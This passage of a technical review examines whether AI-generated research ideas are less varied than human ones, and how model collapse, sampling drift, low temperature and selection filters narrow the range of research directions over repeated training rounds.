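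None of the experiments on research ideas described here compared a model before and after post-training, so they do not show how much of the repetition post-training causes. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) looks for the origin of similar outputs in base models. Shared training data could explain why models from different companies produce similar outputs. Jiang and colleagues mention overlapping data sources and training on text from other models as possible causes, but developers disclose too little for outsiders to test either. The lack of null hypotheses is easier to trace to data, because the bias in scientific publishing is well documented.

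Part of the repetition also comes from the prompts. In the product-idea experiments, GPT-4o's mean pairwise distance rose from 0.679 to 0.757 when the prompts described randomly generated people, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, compared with 0.773 for the students' ideas. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet raised it only to 0.686, so the variation in the prompt had to be relevant to the task. Asking the model to make its ideas bolder made them more alike, because it added a scent to many of the products.

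A higher embedding distance does not guarantee more distinct ideas, however. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for metaphors in five ways meant to encourage originality. The embeddings became much more varied, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0 under the best wordings, a change too small to rule out chance.

### Whether the human comparison is fair

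Publication removes some of the repetition among human ideas. Reviewers reject work that repeats earlier papers, and authors drop projects when they discover that someone else has done them. The AI ideas in these comparisons were not screened for overlap in this way, which could make human researchers look more varied than they are. Reviewers may also reject unusual work, which would make human researchers look less varied.

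The students' product ideas avoid this problem because they had not gone through publication. They were still much more varied than GPT-4's, with a mean pairwise distance of 0.773 against 0.585. When the researchers had all the ideas rephrased, 80% to 90% of the difference remained, so most of it did not come from style. Publication alone therefore does not explain why human ideas are more varied, at least for products.

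Another objection is that the studies compare one model with many people. Each of the 11,683 papers in Chen and colleagues' sample came from its own team, with its own training and interests. A single researcher asked for thousands of ideas would also repeat favorite approaches. Mixing models can bring the diversity of their ideas closer to that of people's. A pool of product ideas from four companies' models had a mean pairwise distance of 0.763, not significantly different from the students' score. But Tang and Yang's combined pool was still less diverse than human papers, even though it drew on several models and ways of organizing the work.

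It is reasonable to compare one model with many people when studying a retraining loop, because the concern is that one model will do work that many researchers would otherwise share. The comparison would be unfair only if it were used to judge how imaginative a model is relative to an individual scientist.

Greater human variety is not always an advantage, since some of the added ideas may be bad. Among the product ideas, the further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less willing potential customers were to buy it. The students and the model produced equal numbers of ideas that scored high on both novelty and purchase intent. In contrast, *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) found that people's ideas tended to be more creative when they covered new ground, but for AI this link weakened or reversed. Neither study measured the value of research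 ideas, which can take years to become clear.

### Newer and reasoning models

Newer models only sometimes do better. GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, scored 0.756 on the product task, up from 0.585 for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. But o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored only 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organizers. The recent models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had an average similarity of 0.805 among their own answers to the same request. Jiang and colleagues found about the same in older models, though the comparison is rough because the requests differed.

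Stronger models do not consistently produce more varied research ideas. In Chen and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to human variety, but within the GPT-OSS, Qwen and DeepSeek families, the larger model had less varied motivations than the smaller one. In Tang and Yang's experiment, GPT-5.4's ideas were the most tightly clustered, with an average distance from the center of their research area of 0.303, compared with 0.319 to 0.340 for the smaller models and 0.362 for human papers. GPT-5.4 worked only with papers from 2022, so its task was not exactly the same as the other models'.

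The evidence also conflicts on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Bao and colleagues found that these models explored a wider range of hypotheses than conventional chat models, but the researchers could not reliably say whether that range matched human scientists'. Chen and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in two models and found the opposite. With reasoning on, the share of bridge motivations rose from 49.7% to 71.1% in Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

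The two studies measured different things, so both results could be correct. Bao and colleagues compared the content of hypotheses, while Chen and colleagues compared the types of motivation and method. A reasoning model could propose ideas on more subjects while relying more heavily on one formula. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning better because they kept everything else about the model the same, but they tested only two models. Bao and colleagues tested more models, but their reasoning and chat models also differed in other ways.

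## How copying alone removes rare ideas

The argument's second premise is that training on a finite sample loses rare ideas. The simplest way to test this is to leave out the filter, so that every idea the model writes goes into the next training set and any loss of diversity must come from the copying.

### How model collapse unfolds

Research on this question began with text and images, not research ideas. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of error that build up when each model trains on the output of the one before. They build up because each model learns the previous model's errors as if they were real data and adds its own. The main kind is sampling error, which occurs when a finite dataset leaves out some rare events by chance. The second comes from a model's limited capacity, as when someone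 fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The third comes from biases in the training method, which remain even with unlimited data.

Shumailov and colleagues divide the resulting collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events, but its average performance may barely change because those events count for little in the average. In late collapse, its output looks little like the original data and often varies far less.

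They proved that both stages must happen in a simple case where sampling is the only error. Suppose a model chooses from a fixed list of outcomes and each new model exactly copies the frequencies in its training sample. An outcome missing from one sample can never return, so the list shrinks until only one remains. Each outcome's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability, so which one survives depends on luck and initial popularity, not merit.

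### The experiment on a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text split into passages of 64 tokens (words or parts of words). They gave the model each passage and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and had it write another.

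The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text instead left it 20 to 28 points higher than that. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

Later generations of the model produced more passages to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but also more that it would never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors. A collapsing model can therefore still produce unusual output, but this output consists of errors rather than the rare content in the original data.

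Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight in 28 papers. They note that in an earlier version of this experiment, perplexity rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That is not collapse if the word means error that grows without limit. For research ideas, the most relevant definition is the disappearance of the tail of the real data, which can happen while average error stays stable.

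### Sampling drift among research directions

The same reasoning applies to research directions. Suppose a round draws N ideas from a model, and the next model proposes each direction exactly as often as it appeared among those N ideas. A direction with share p is missing from the sample with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ.

With N = 200, a direction with a 1% share has a 13% chance of vanishing in one round, and one with a 0.1% share has an 82% chance. Riis (2026) notes in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that copying does not push rare items downward on average. A direction's expected share stays the same from one round to the next because possible gains balance possible losses. Although a direction can recover from a low share, copying cannot bring it back once its share reaches zero.

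The effect on overall diversity also has a simple formula. Let G be the chance that two ideas drawn at random from the model belong to different directions. Each of the two ideas copies the direction of one of the N training ideas. With probability 1/N they both copy the same training idea, so their directions match. Otherwise they copy two separate training ideas, which differ with the previous round's probability G. The average G therefore shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/N) per round, and after t rounds

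Gₜ = G₀ × (1 − 1/N)ᵗ.

Geneticists use the Wright-Fisher model to describe how small populations lose gene variants by chance. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that a learner that copies observed frequencies follows this model exactly. With N = 200, about 61% of the initial diversity remains after 100 rounds, and half remains after about 138.

Rare directions disappear much sooner than that, as the table shows.

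| Initial share of the direction | Ideas per round | Chance of vanishing in one round | Chance of vanishing within ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 13% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 82% | 97% |
| 1% | 2,000 | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 14% | 71% |

After ten rounds of 200 ideas, most directions that began with a 1% share have gone, but G has fallen by only 5%.

N is the number of ideas that enter training, not the number the model writes. A filter that kept 20 of every 200 ideas at random would not favor any direction, but it would speed up the drift by reducing N to 20. Less than 1% of the initial diversity would then remain after 100 rounds.

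### How real models depart from the formula

The formula assumes that the model exactly reproduces the shares in its training data, that it draws ideas independently, and that each round trains only on ideas from the round before. It also assumes that nobody adds a new direction. A neural network breaks the first assumption, since it can produce an idea absent from its last training set. It may retain the idea from earlier training or reach it by combining others.

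In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) measured this effect, starting with a simple model that predicts each word from counts of short word sequences. Le trained the model on *On the Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick*. After 12 generations of copying, the training text kept 20% of its rare words for *On the Origin of Species* and 18% for *Moby-Dick*. The drift formula predicted the same figures without being fitted to the data.

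Le then repeated the OPT-125m experiment with random sampling and no human text in the prompts. Perplexity rose from 47 to 102 over ten generations, but the training text kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% expected from drift. This is probably because every generation restarted from the same pretrained model, which could supply words missing from the latest sample. A research loop that restarts from a pretrained model should have similar partial protection.

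Gilestro found that two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, which slowed the loss of variety. An image generator lost variety faster than the formula predicts because it concentrated on its most common outputs. When trained on its own drawings of handwritten digits, it went from 30 kinds of digit to one within 15 generations. Language models also generate sequences, so they may behave more like the first two networks, but Gilestro's networks were far smaller and simpler.

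Copying can also remove scientific content. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) compared models trained on earlier models' answers with models trained each time on the original human data. With repeated copying, the answers named diseases and chemicals less accurately, and the source text supported fewer of the answers.

### Low temperature removes the tail systematically

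Sampling drift leaves a direction's expected share unchanged, but generating text at a low temperature can reduce it. If the model chose directly among directions, a temperature of τ would make each direction's share proportional to

p^(1/τ).

At τ = 1 the shares stay the same, and below 1 the common directions gain share. In the earlier example, ten common directions have 9% shares each and ten rare ones have 1% each. At τ = 0.5, each rare direction's share falls to 0.12%. If the next model copies those shares and also generates at τ = 0.5, the share falls to about 0.0015%. Drawing more ideas does not prevent this loss, because the loss is not due to chance.

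In practice, temperature acts on each token, not on whole ideas, so its effect on research directions could be much weaker. A model might use more predictable wording and still propose a rare method. The effect on text is clearer. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list low temperature among the settings that prune rare events from the next training set, along with rules that allow only the most probable tokens. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that when models trained on each other's stories, error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

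In the original OPT-125m experiment, Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. Their experiment therefore combined sampling drift with a preference for common text. Le's version removed that preference and still lost rare words, so beam search cannot fully explain the loss.

### Adding new data instead of replacing old data

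The main objection to these results is that they depend on discarding earlier data. In the basic experiments, each model's output replaces the previous training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared this with accumulation, in which each model's output is added to the original data and all earlier output.

Researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories, starting each new model from scratch. Error on real stories rose with every round when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to the old ones. Adding stories also gives later models more data, so the researchers also tried replacing the old stories with a growing number of generated ones. Error still rose, though more slowly, which suggests that the original data matter as well as the quantity.

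A proof for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, explains the difference. If c is the error of the first model, then after n rounds

error with replacement = c × n

error with accumulation = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ c × π²/6.

If each round's data replace the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of squared error. If the data accumulate instead, the data from round i make up 1/i of the training set when they are added, so they add 1/i² as much squared error as the first round did. After 100 rounds, the total is 100 times the first round's error with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation.

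Sampling drift slows in the same way. If every round adds N ideas to a growing pool and the next model copies each direction's share of the whole pool, round k multiplies diversity G by 1 − 1/(Nk²) on average. With N = 200, about 99% of the initial diversity survives, however many rounds follow. Directions stay in the pool once they enter it, but accumulation cannot recover those the first sample missed, and a direction with a 0.1% share has an 82% chance of being absent from the first 200 ideas.

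A model can also lose the tail of its data even when its error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces and found that accumulation preserved major differences, such as gender, but the faces became less varied, and details such as glasses and accessories seemed to vanish. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulated synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Schaeffer and colleagues consider catastrophic collapse unlikely but still expect models to lose some of the real data's tail, though they say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

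Developers who lack the computing power to train on all the data they have kept can instead train each model on a fixed-size sample of it. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites earlier work that found gradual degradation with this method. As generated data accumulates, it leaves less room in each sample for the original material.

### What large-scale synthetic training has found

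Developers now train models on very large amounts of synthetic text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for one recent model, of which about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text. Training on this scale suggests that synthetic data does not always ruin a model.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025) trained more than 1,000 models to find out which kinds of synthetic data help. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained only on web text. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbook-style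 passages that a model wrote from outlines gave notably worse results.

A model that rephrases web pages starts from human writing, so the variety of the web carries over into the synthetic text, while a model that writes textbook passages from scratch has to supply more of the variety itself. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that a dataset written from scratch did worse than every rephrasing method tested, and that the variety gained from prompts leveled off at about 20 billion tokens. Proposing research ideas is more like writing from scratch than rephrasing, unless the model's prompts contain varied human papers.

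*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The 600-million-parameter version came within 0.7 percentage points of a similar-sized Qwen model on open-ended tasks, after training on far fewer tokens. Prompting one large model with rotating instructions produced a narrow range of questions, so the developers trained a separate model to write questions and randomly assigned it features such as the type of question and the kind of user. The models still did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge, which the seed articles covered only in part.

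Other results suggest that narrowing persists even when training works. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) found that text from an unconstrained generator was more predictable than human text and missed the long tail of human text. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that semantic diversity grows slowly as developers generate more synthetic data, and that larger models respond to documents with the same meaning much as they do to exact copies, so repetition may harm them more.

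These results are stronger evidence against sudden collapse than against gradual loss of rare content. Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic data, whereas sampling drift builds up over many rounds. They also judged models mainly by average error, which can improve while rare content disappears.

### Which case automated research resembles

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that accumulation is the realistic case because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They add that total collapse takes longer as the training set grows. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, collapse in their simple model would go unnoticed for trillions of generations. But that estimate is for models trained on the whole web. With 200 ideas per round, sampling drift would eliminate rare directions within the first few rounds and leave a single direction after a few hundred.

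Research loops fall between accumulation and replacement. Polu and colleagues' theorem prover trained on proofs from every round, which is accumulation. Si and colleagues updated their model on each new batch of 128 ideas, which is closer to replacement, although each update started from the previous round's parameters. Le found that inheriting parameters helps models retain facts when the world stays the same, but makes them keep more outdated facts when it changes. A research model could similarly keep producing ideas in an old direction after its best results have run out.

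The scientific literature accumulates because journals do not discard old papers, but a model's training set may not if its developers favor recent work or sample from a literature that machines increasingly write. Riis's mathematics covers a corpus that replaces only part of its content each round. If a pool of 200 ideas replaces 20 at a time, it keeps about 95% of its diversity after 100 rounds, compared with 61% for full replacement. Partial replacement only delays the loss, because the pool reaches the same 61% after 1,000 rounds, when it has replaced as many ideas as full replacement does in 100.

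None of these works measures what share of research machines now write, and that share alone would not show how much diversity is being lost. In Gilestro's model, overall diversity depends mainly on the number of human samples that enter each round, not on the fraction of the data they make up. Under that model, a large increase in machine-written papers would do little harm as long as people kept publishing as many varied papers of their own and developers kept training on them.

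Le argues that people who can consult a model have less reason to find things out for themselves, so better models may reduce the fresh knowledge available to later models. Counting human authors would miss part of this loss, because a person who writes up a chatbot's suggestion may add little that the model lacked.

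## How filtering concentrates what is left

Sampling drift removes rare research directions by chance. The argument's third premise is that a filter can systematically favor some directions over others. This effect compounds because each round starts from a mix of directions that the filter has already changed.

### Repeatedly keeping the preferred idea

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the eventual effect of this compounding in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, using image generators as their example. A service such as Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, the user enlarges a favorite, and the enlarged pictures end up in datasets that can train later models. The same mathematics applies to a loop that generates several research ideas and keeps a preferred one.

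Each idea x has a reward r(x). In every round, the model draws K ideas, and the filter picks one of them with probability proportional to exp(r(x)). If one idea's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the filter picks it in 52.5% of direct comparisons between the two. The training set consists of many such picks, and the next model reproduces the frequencies in that set exactly.

The effect on an idea's share takes two steps to derive. Among K candidates, idea x appears about K × pₜ(x) times, where pₜ(x) is its share in round t. When K is large, the exp(r) values of all the candidates add up to about K × Z, where Z is their average under the current model, so each copy of x wins with probability exp(r(x)) / (K × Z). Multiplying the two gives

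pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × exp(r(x)) / Z.

Each round multiplies every idea's share by exp(r), then divides by Z so that the shares add up to one again. After t rounds, the shares are proportional to p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x)). Ferbach and colleagues point out that this matches the formula for preference training with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of picking and retraining therefore have the same effect as one run of preference training with β = 0.1.

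The table follows three directions with starting shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5.

| Round | Direction A | Direction B | Direction C | Average reward | Effective directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.98 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00002 | 0.99 | 1.3 |

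Direction B's share shrinks even though B is nearly as good as A. The share rises very slightly in the first round, when B's reward is above the average, and falls once the average has risen past B's reward. Most of the improvement in reward comes early. Between rounds 10 and 20, the average reward rises by only about 0.01, while B loses more than half its share.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. In each round, the average of exp(r), where r is an idea's reward, rises by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the improvement stops only when all remaining ideas have the same reward. The distribution converges to the starting distribution restricted to the ideas with the highest reward, and ideas that tie for the highest reward keep their original shares relative to each other. Measured scores rarely tie exactly, so a loop that ran long enough could end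 with a single idea.

A small K slows the process but doesn't change its end point. When rewards differ only slightly, picking from K candidates changes the shares at about (K − 1)/K of the rate the formula predicts, which is half the rate for two candidates and three-quarters for four.

The team tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images and the filter kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes, as expected. A second filter was not intended to favor any class and rewarded images that the classifier labeled with high confidence. The class shares still grew steadily more uneven, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than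 for others.

### Exact yes-or-no filters

A filter that passes every valid idea and rejects every invalid one does not change the balance among valid ideas, because it raises all their shares by the same factor. Two valid directions with shares of 10% and 1% remain in a ratio of ten to one, however many rounds follow. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) treats this filtered distribution as the ideal target for training, since it is the closest to the original model of all distributions that give only correct answers.

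Any narrowing among valid ideas must then have another cause, such as sampling drift or, in some cases, the training method. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning loses variety because of how it measures the mismatch between a model and its target. The measure heavily penalizes putting probability on invalid answers but hardly penalizes ignoring some of the valid ones. Fine-tuning on accepted samples from the original model uses the opposite measure, which penalizes omissions, so it keeps more variety but produces more invalid answers. Both measures are zero when the model matches the target perfectly, so the difference matters only because real training doesn't achieve a perfect match.

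Some developers also drop the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the remaining objective is the total probability of correct outputs. A model that splits its probability evenly between two correct methods scores the same as one that always uses the first, so if chance or the details of training favor one method, the objective does not restore the other.

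### Unequal pass rates

A direction's share also depends on how often its ideas pass the filter. Suppose two directions start with equal shares, and 50% of the ideas pass in one and 40% in the other. Each round multiplies the ratio of their shares by 50/40, or 1.25. After ten rounds the ratio is 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, so the shares are about 90% and 10%. After 21 rounds they are 99% and 1%. A yes-or-no filter with unequal pass rates thus has the same effect on directions as a graded one, and a ratio of 1.25 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.22.

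This calculation assumes that the pass rates stay the same. If the filter accepts all valid ideas and no others, and the model learns to produce only the valid ideas in each direction, everything passes from the second round on and the shares stay at 56% and 44%. The compounding continues when it is easier for the model to learn which directions succeed than which ideas within them will succeed. This may often be true of research, because each round calls for new ideas whose success nobody can predict. The compounding also continues when the filter keeps rejecting valid ideas from one direction more often than from the other.

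Errors that affect all directions equally do much less harm. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports an experiment that added errors to the filter while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a clean filter, the model solved 70.1% of problems at least once in 32 attempts. Rejecting 10% of correct answers at random lowered this only to 69.3%, and accepting 10% of incorrect answers lowered it to 67.7%. Random rejection reduces every direction's pass rate by the same proportion, so it doesn't change their relative shares, apart from the extra sampling drift from a smaller training set. The paper's mathematics does not cover errors that depend on the kind of answer, which are the errors that would shift a model between research directions.

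### What happens behind a biased filter

The theory of Ferbach and colleagues describes what the filter rewards, but not whether the filter is right. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a true answer to compare the filter against. They studied linear regression, where the model estimates unknown coefficients from noisy data. The filter has its own estimate of the coefficients, which may be wrong, and accepts a generated data point only if it lies close enough to that estimate's prediction. The model then fits new coefficients to the accepted points and generates more.

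One round of filtering can bring the model closer to the truth, even when the filter's estimate is somewhat wrong. A model trained on little real data has a large random error, and discarding implausible points reduces it. Filtering also biases the model toward the filter's mistake, but the model still improves as long as the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias.

Yi and colleagues proved that, over many rounds, the model's estimate converges to the filter's estimate if the number of accepted points keeps growing. Suppose the true value is 10, the filter's estimate is 9, and the model starts at 13. If each round halves the model's distance from the filter's estimate, the model moves to 11, 10, 9.5 and 9.25. Its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds, then rises toward 1. Someone who stopped measuring after two rounds would conclude that the filter worked perfectly. In the proof,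 a stricter filter changes how fast the model converges but not the estimate it converges to.

Experiments with larger models showed the early gains and the plateau. The team trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. Its best score on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for the same kind of generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without a filter, the images degraded badly. When the team trained the filter on fewer real images, progress stalled sooner or reversed. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved for several rounds and then leveled off. Its filter kept the 12.5% of summaries closest to human-written ones.

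In the digit experiment, the researchers kept the most realistic tenth of the images separately for each digit because, they explain, easily generated digits would otherwise have dominated the training set. They say that even with this quota, the filter disproportionately rejected forms that were harder to generate, which they give as one reason for the plateau.

### Filtering against an incomplete reference

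A filter can be accurate in the areas its reference data covers and still reject valid ideas from outside them. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for institutions, such as hospitals, that cannot pool their records. Each one checks generated data against its own records. If a rare but real case is missing from those records, the filter cannot distinguish it from a bad sample and discards it.

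In their main theorem, Qiao and colleagues proved that if a filter always keeps the samples closest to one target, variety falls to zero even when all the old data stay in the pool, which would otherwise protect against sampling drift. This happens because the accepted samples are narrower than the pool they came from, and the original data make up an ever smaller part of the total. The decline follows a power law, so it is fast at first and then very slow. The proof assumes that the data follow a bell curve and that there is a single target.

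Keeping old data slows the narrowing. In the example of two directions with pass rates of 50% and 40%, suppose each round adds a batch of accepted ideas as large as the original set, and the next model copies the shares in the whole pool. After ten rounds the favored direction has 61% of the pool, instead of the 90% it reaches when new ideas replace old ones. After 100 rounds it has about 71%. Developers would therefore have far more time to notice the loss of diversity.

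The team's image experiments only partly support the theory. They divided real images unevenly among ten parties, so that each had a skewed reference set, and ran ten rounds with three existing filtering methods. They measured variety by recall, roughly the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. On CIFAR-10, the three methods had a recall of 0.35 to 0.47, compared with 0.48 for random selection. On two other image sets, one of them of faces, the same methods matched or beat random selection. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that even a skewed reference set captures their basic features. Research ideas probably have less structure in common than faces do, but nobody has run the comparison.

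### Filters used for research

These results come from images, text and regression. None of the studies measured how often a filter lets through ideas from different research directions, so applying the results to research requires some inference.

Benchmark scores probably favor ideas that are easy to run. Suppose a coding agent can implement 90% of proposed learning-rate changes but only 60% of proposed new architectures, and the ideas that run are equally good in both groups. If every idea that runs passes the filter, the ratio of learning-rate changes to new architectures grows by a factor of 1.5 each round. Starting from equal shares, learning-rate changes would make up 88% of the ideas after five rounds. This would happen even if every score were accurate, because the loop does not distinguish bad ideas from ideas its coding agent could not implement. A time limit, such as the 25 minutes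 that Si and colleagues allowed each run, similarly penalizes ideas that help only in longer runs.

Model judges probably favor familiar ideas. A model that learned to review from published papers has seen few examples of what journals tend to reject. Such judges are likely to filter out null hypotheses, which models already neglect, because a judge trained on the same literature could mark down the few that appear. Human raters have a similar bias, as shown by the scientists who preferred hypotheses resembling their own.

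Filters in series can offset each other's biases, because their pass rates multiply. The AI Scientist, for example, has a novelty check and later a reviewer model. If the novelty check passes a familiar direction 40% of the time and an unfamiliar one 50% of the time, and the reviewer passes them 50% and 40% of the time, both directions pass 20% of the time overall. Developers could find out whether the biases offset by recording acceptance rates by direction at each stage.

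Unequal pass rates are not a problem if the favored direction really is better. In the idealized theory, repeated selection ends with the best ideas the model could produce at the start. In practice, that depends on the measured reward matching an idea's real value and on the best idea appearing in the samples, which is far from certain when its direction is rare. Selection also uses only the results so far, and a direction that passes less often today may contain the approach that works once the favored direction is exhausted.

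The effect also depends on how the filter scores success. Suppose every idea in a safe direction has a reward of 0.5, while 5% of ideas in a risky direction have a reward of 3 and the rest have zero. A yes-or-no filter with a threshold of 0.4 passes all the safe ideas and 5% of the risky ones, so the risky direction shrinks twentyfold relative to the safe one in one round. Under the exp(r) rule, a direction grows in proportion to its average exp(r), which is 1.65 for the safe direction and 1.95 for the risky one, so the risky direction gains. A graded filter like this one narrows the choice among valid ideas, but it can preserve a direction whose rare successes are large.

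That protection depends on the scale of the scores. In Si and colleagues' experiment, a breakthrough scored barely higher than a harmless tweak, so a direction with occasional breakthroughs and many crashes would score lower overall than one made up of harmless tweaks.

### Mixing in outside data

The usual reply to the theory of filtering is that real loops can also train on outside data. If outside data make up a fixed fraction of every training set, each research direction they contain keeps a minimum share. For example, when half the training data come from outside, a direction that makes up 4% of the outside data cannot fall below 2% in a model that copies its training set exactly.

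The floor also changes the loop's final shares. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for these shares when the filter picks from a large number of candidates and its preferences stay fixed. The table shows the results for the three directions, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 and outside data in the original shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

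| Outside data in each training set | Final share of A | Final share of B | Final share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Even 10% outside data prevents the loop from settling on one direction, although C loses three-quarters of its share. The formula assumes that the next model copies its training data exactly and that the supply of outside data never runs out.

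The guarantees for smaller sets of candidates require much more outside data. Ferbach and colleagues proved a limit on how far a model can move from the outside data, but it holds only when those data make up more than (K − 1)/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates. For four candidates, that is 75%. With four candidates and 90% outside data, no idea's share can rise above 1.5 times its share in the outside data. These conditions are sufficient for the proof but may be stricter than necessary. In the team's CIFAR-10 experiment, with two-thirds real images, the class shares stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then leveled off.

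Outside data can protect only the directions they contain. Published papers would protect directions that people have already explored, but not a new direction that the model discovered and the filter rarely passes. Under the theory, developers could also use saved ideas from the original model instead of human work, but this would preserve that model's habits along with its variety.

### Several preferences

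Another reply is that real filters select for different things. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) analyzed a loop with two preferences. For each pick, the loop randomly chooses one preference and applies it to all the candidates. Suppose 60% of the picks use a judge of practicality and 40% a judge of originality. If each judge rates the other's favorites very low, about 60% of the final model's ideas will be the practical favorites and 40% the original ones.

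The split becomes less certain when the preferences overlap. If each judge rates its own favorites 2 points above the other judge's, the theorem guarantees only that the practical ideas end up with a share between about 54% and 69%. If the gap is small enough, the theorem no longer rules out a collapse to one group. Ideas outside both groups still disappear, but the proof assumes that none of them does well enough with both judges to keep growing, which excludes good compromises.

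Disagreement among raters does not by itself preserve variety. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) also lets tastes differ, but in its model each candidate's score varies randomly and separately. With many candidates, the variations average out, and the loop behaves as though it had one rater with average tastes. Without outside data, it converges to the ideas with the highest average appeal. The comparison suggests that a panel of judges should take turns choosing, because averaging their scores before choosing returns the loop to a single preference.

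Zhao and colleagues also found that a small change in rewards can change which direction wins in a loop without outside data. In the three-direction example, raising B's reward from 0.90 to 1.01 would make B the eventual winner instead of A. A small change to a judge's prompt or a benchmark's scoring could therefore decide which direction survives. With enough outside data, a small change in rewards changes the final shares only slightly. For a limited number of candidates, their proof of this requires the same fraction of outside data, more than (K − 1)/K.

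### Preferences that change with the model

A filter's preferences can also shift in response to the ideas it receives. Wei and colleagues modeled users whose tastes drift toward whatever the model currently produces. Without outside data, any item can become the permanent winner if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the users' tastes, because the model produces more of it, the users come to like it more, and they select it more often. The winner can therefore be whichever idea was ahead early on, possibly because of sampling drift, whereas with a fixed filter the idea with the highest reward eventually wins.

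In the team's CIFAR-10 experiment, when users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the generated images to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. With 90% real images in each training set, the classes stayed close to even from either starting point. These runs are weak evidence about the effect of drifting tastes, because a fixed preference for airplanes would also have filled the output with airplanes. Changing how quickly the tastes drifted made little difference to the lock-in.

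Research loops could develop the same feedback if their developers update the judge on recently accepted papers, or if human reviewers get used to the loop's style. A judge that never changes avoids this problem but keeps whatever bias it started with.

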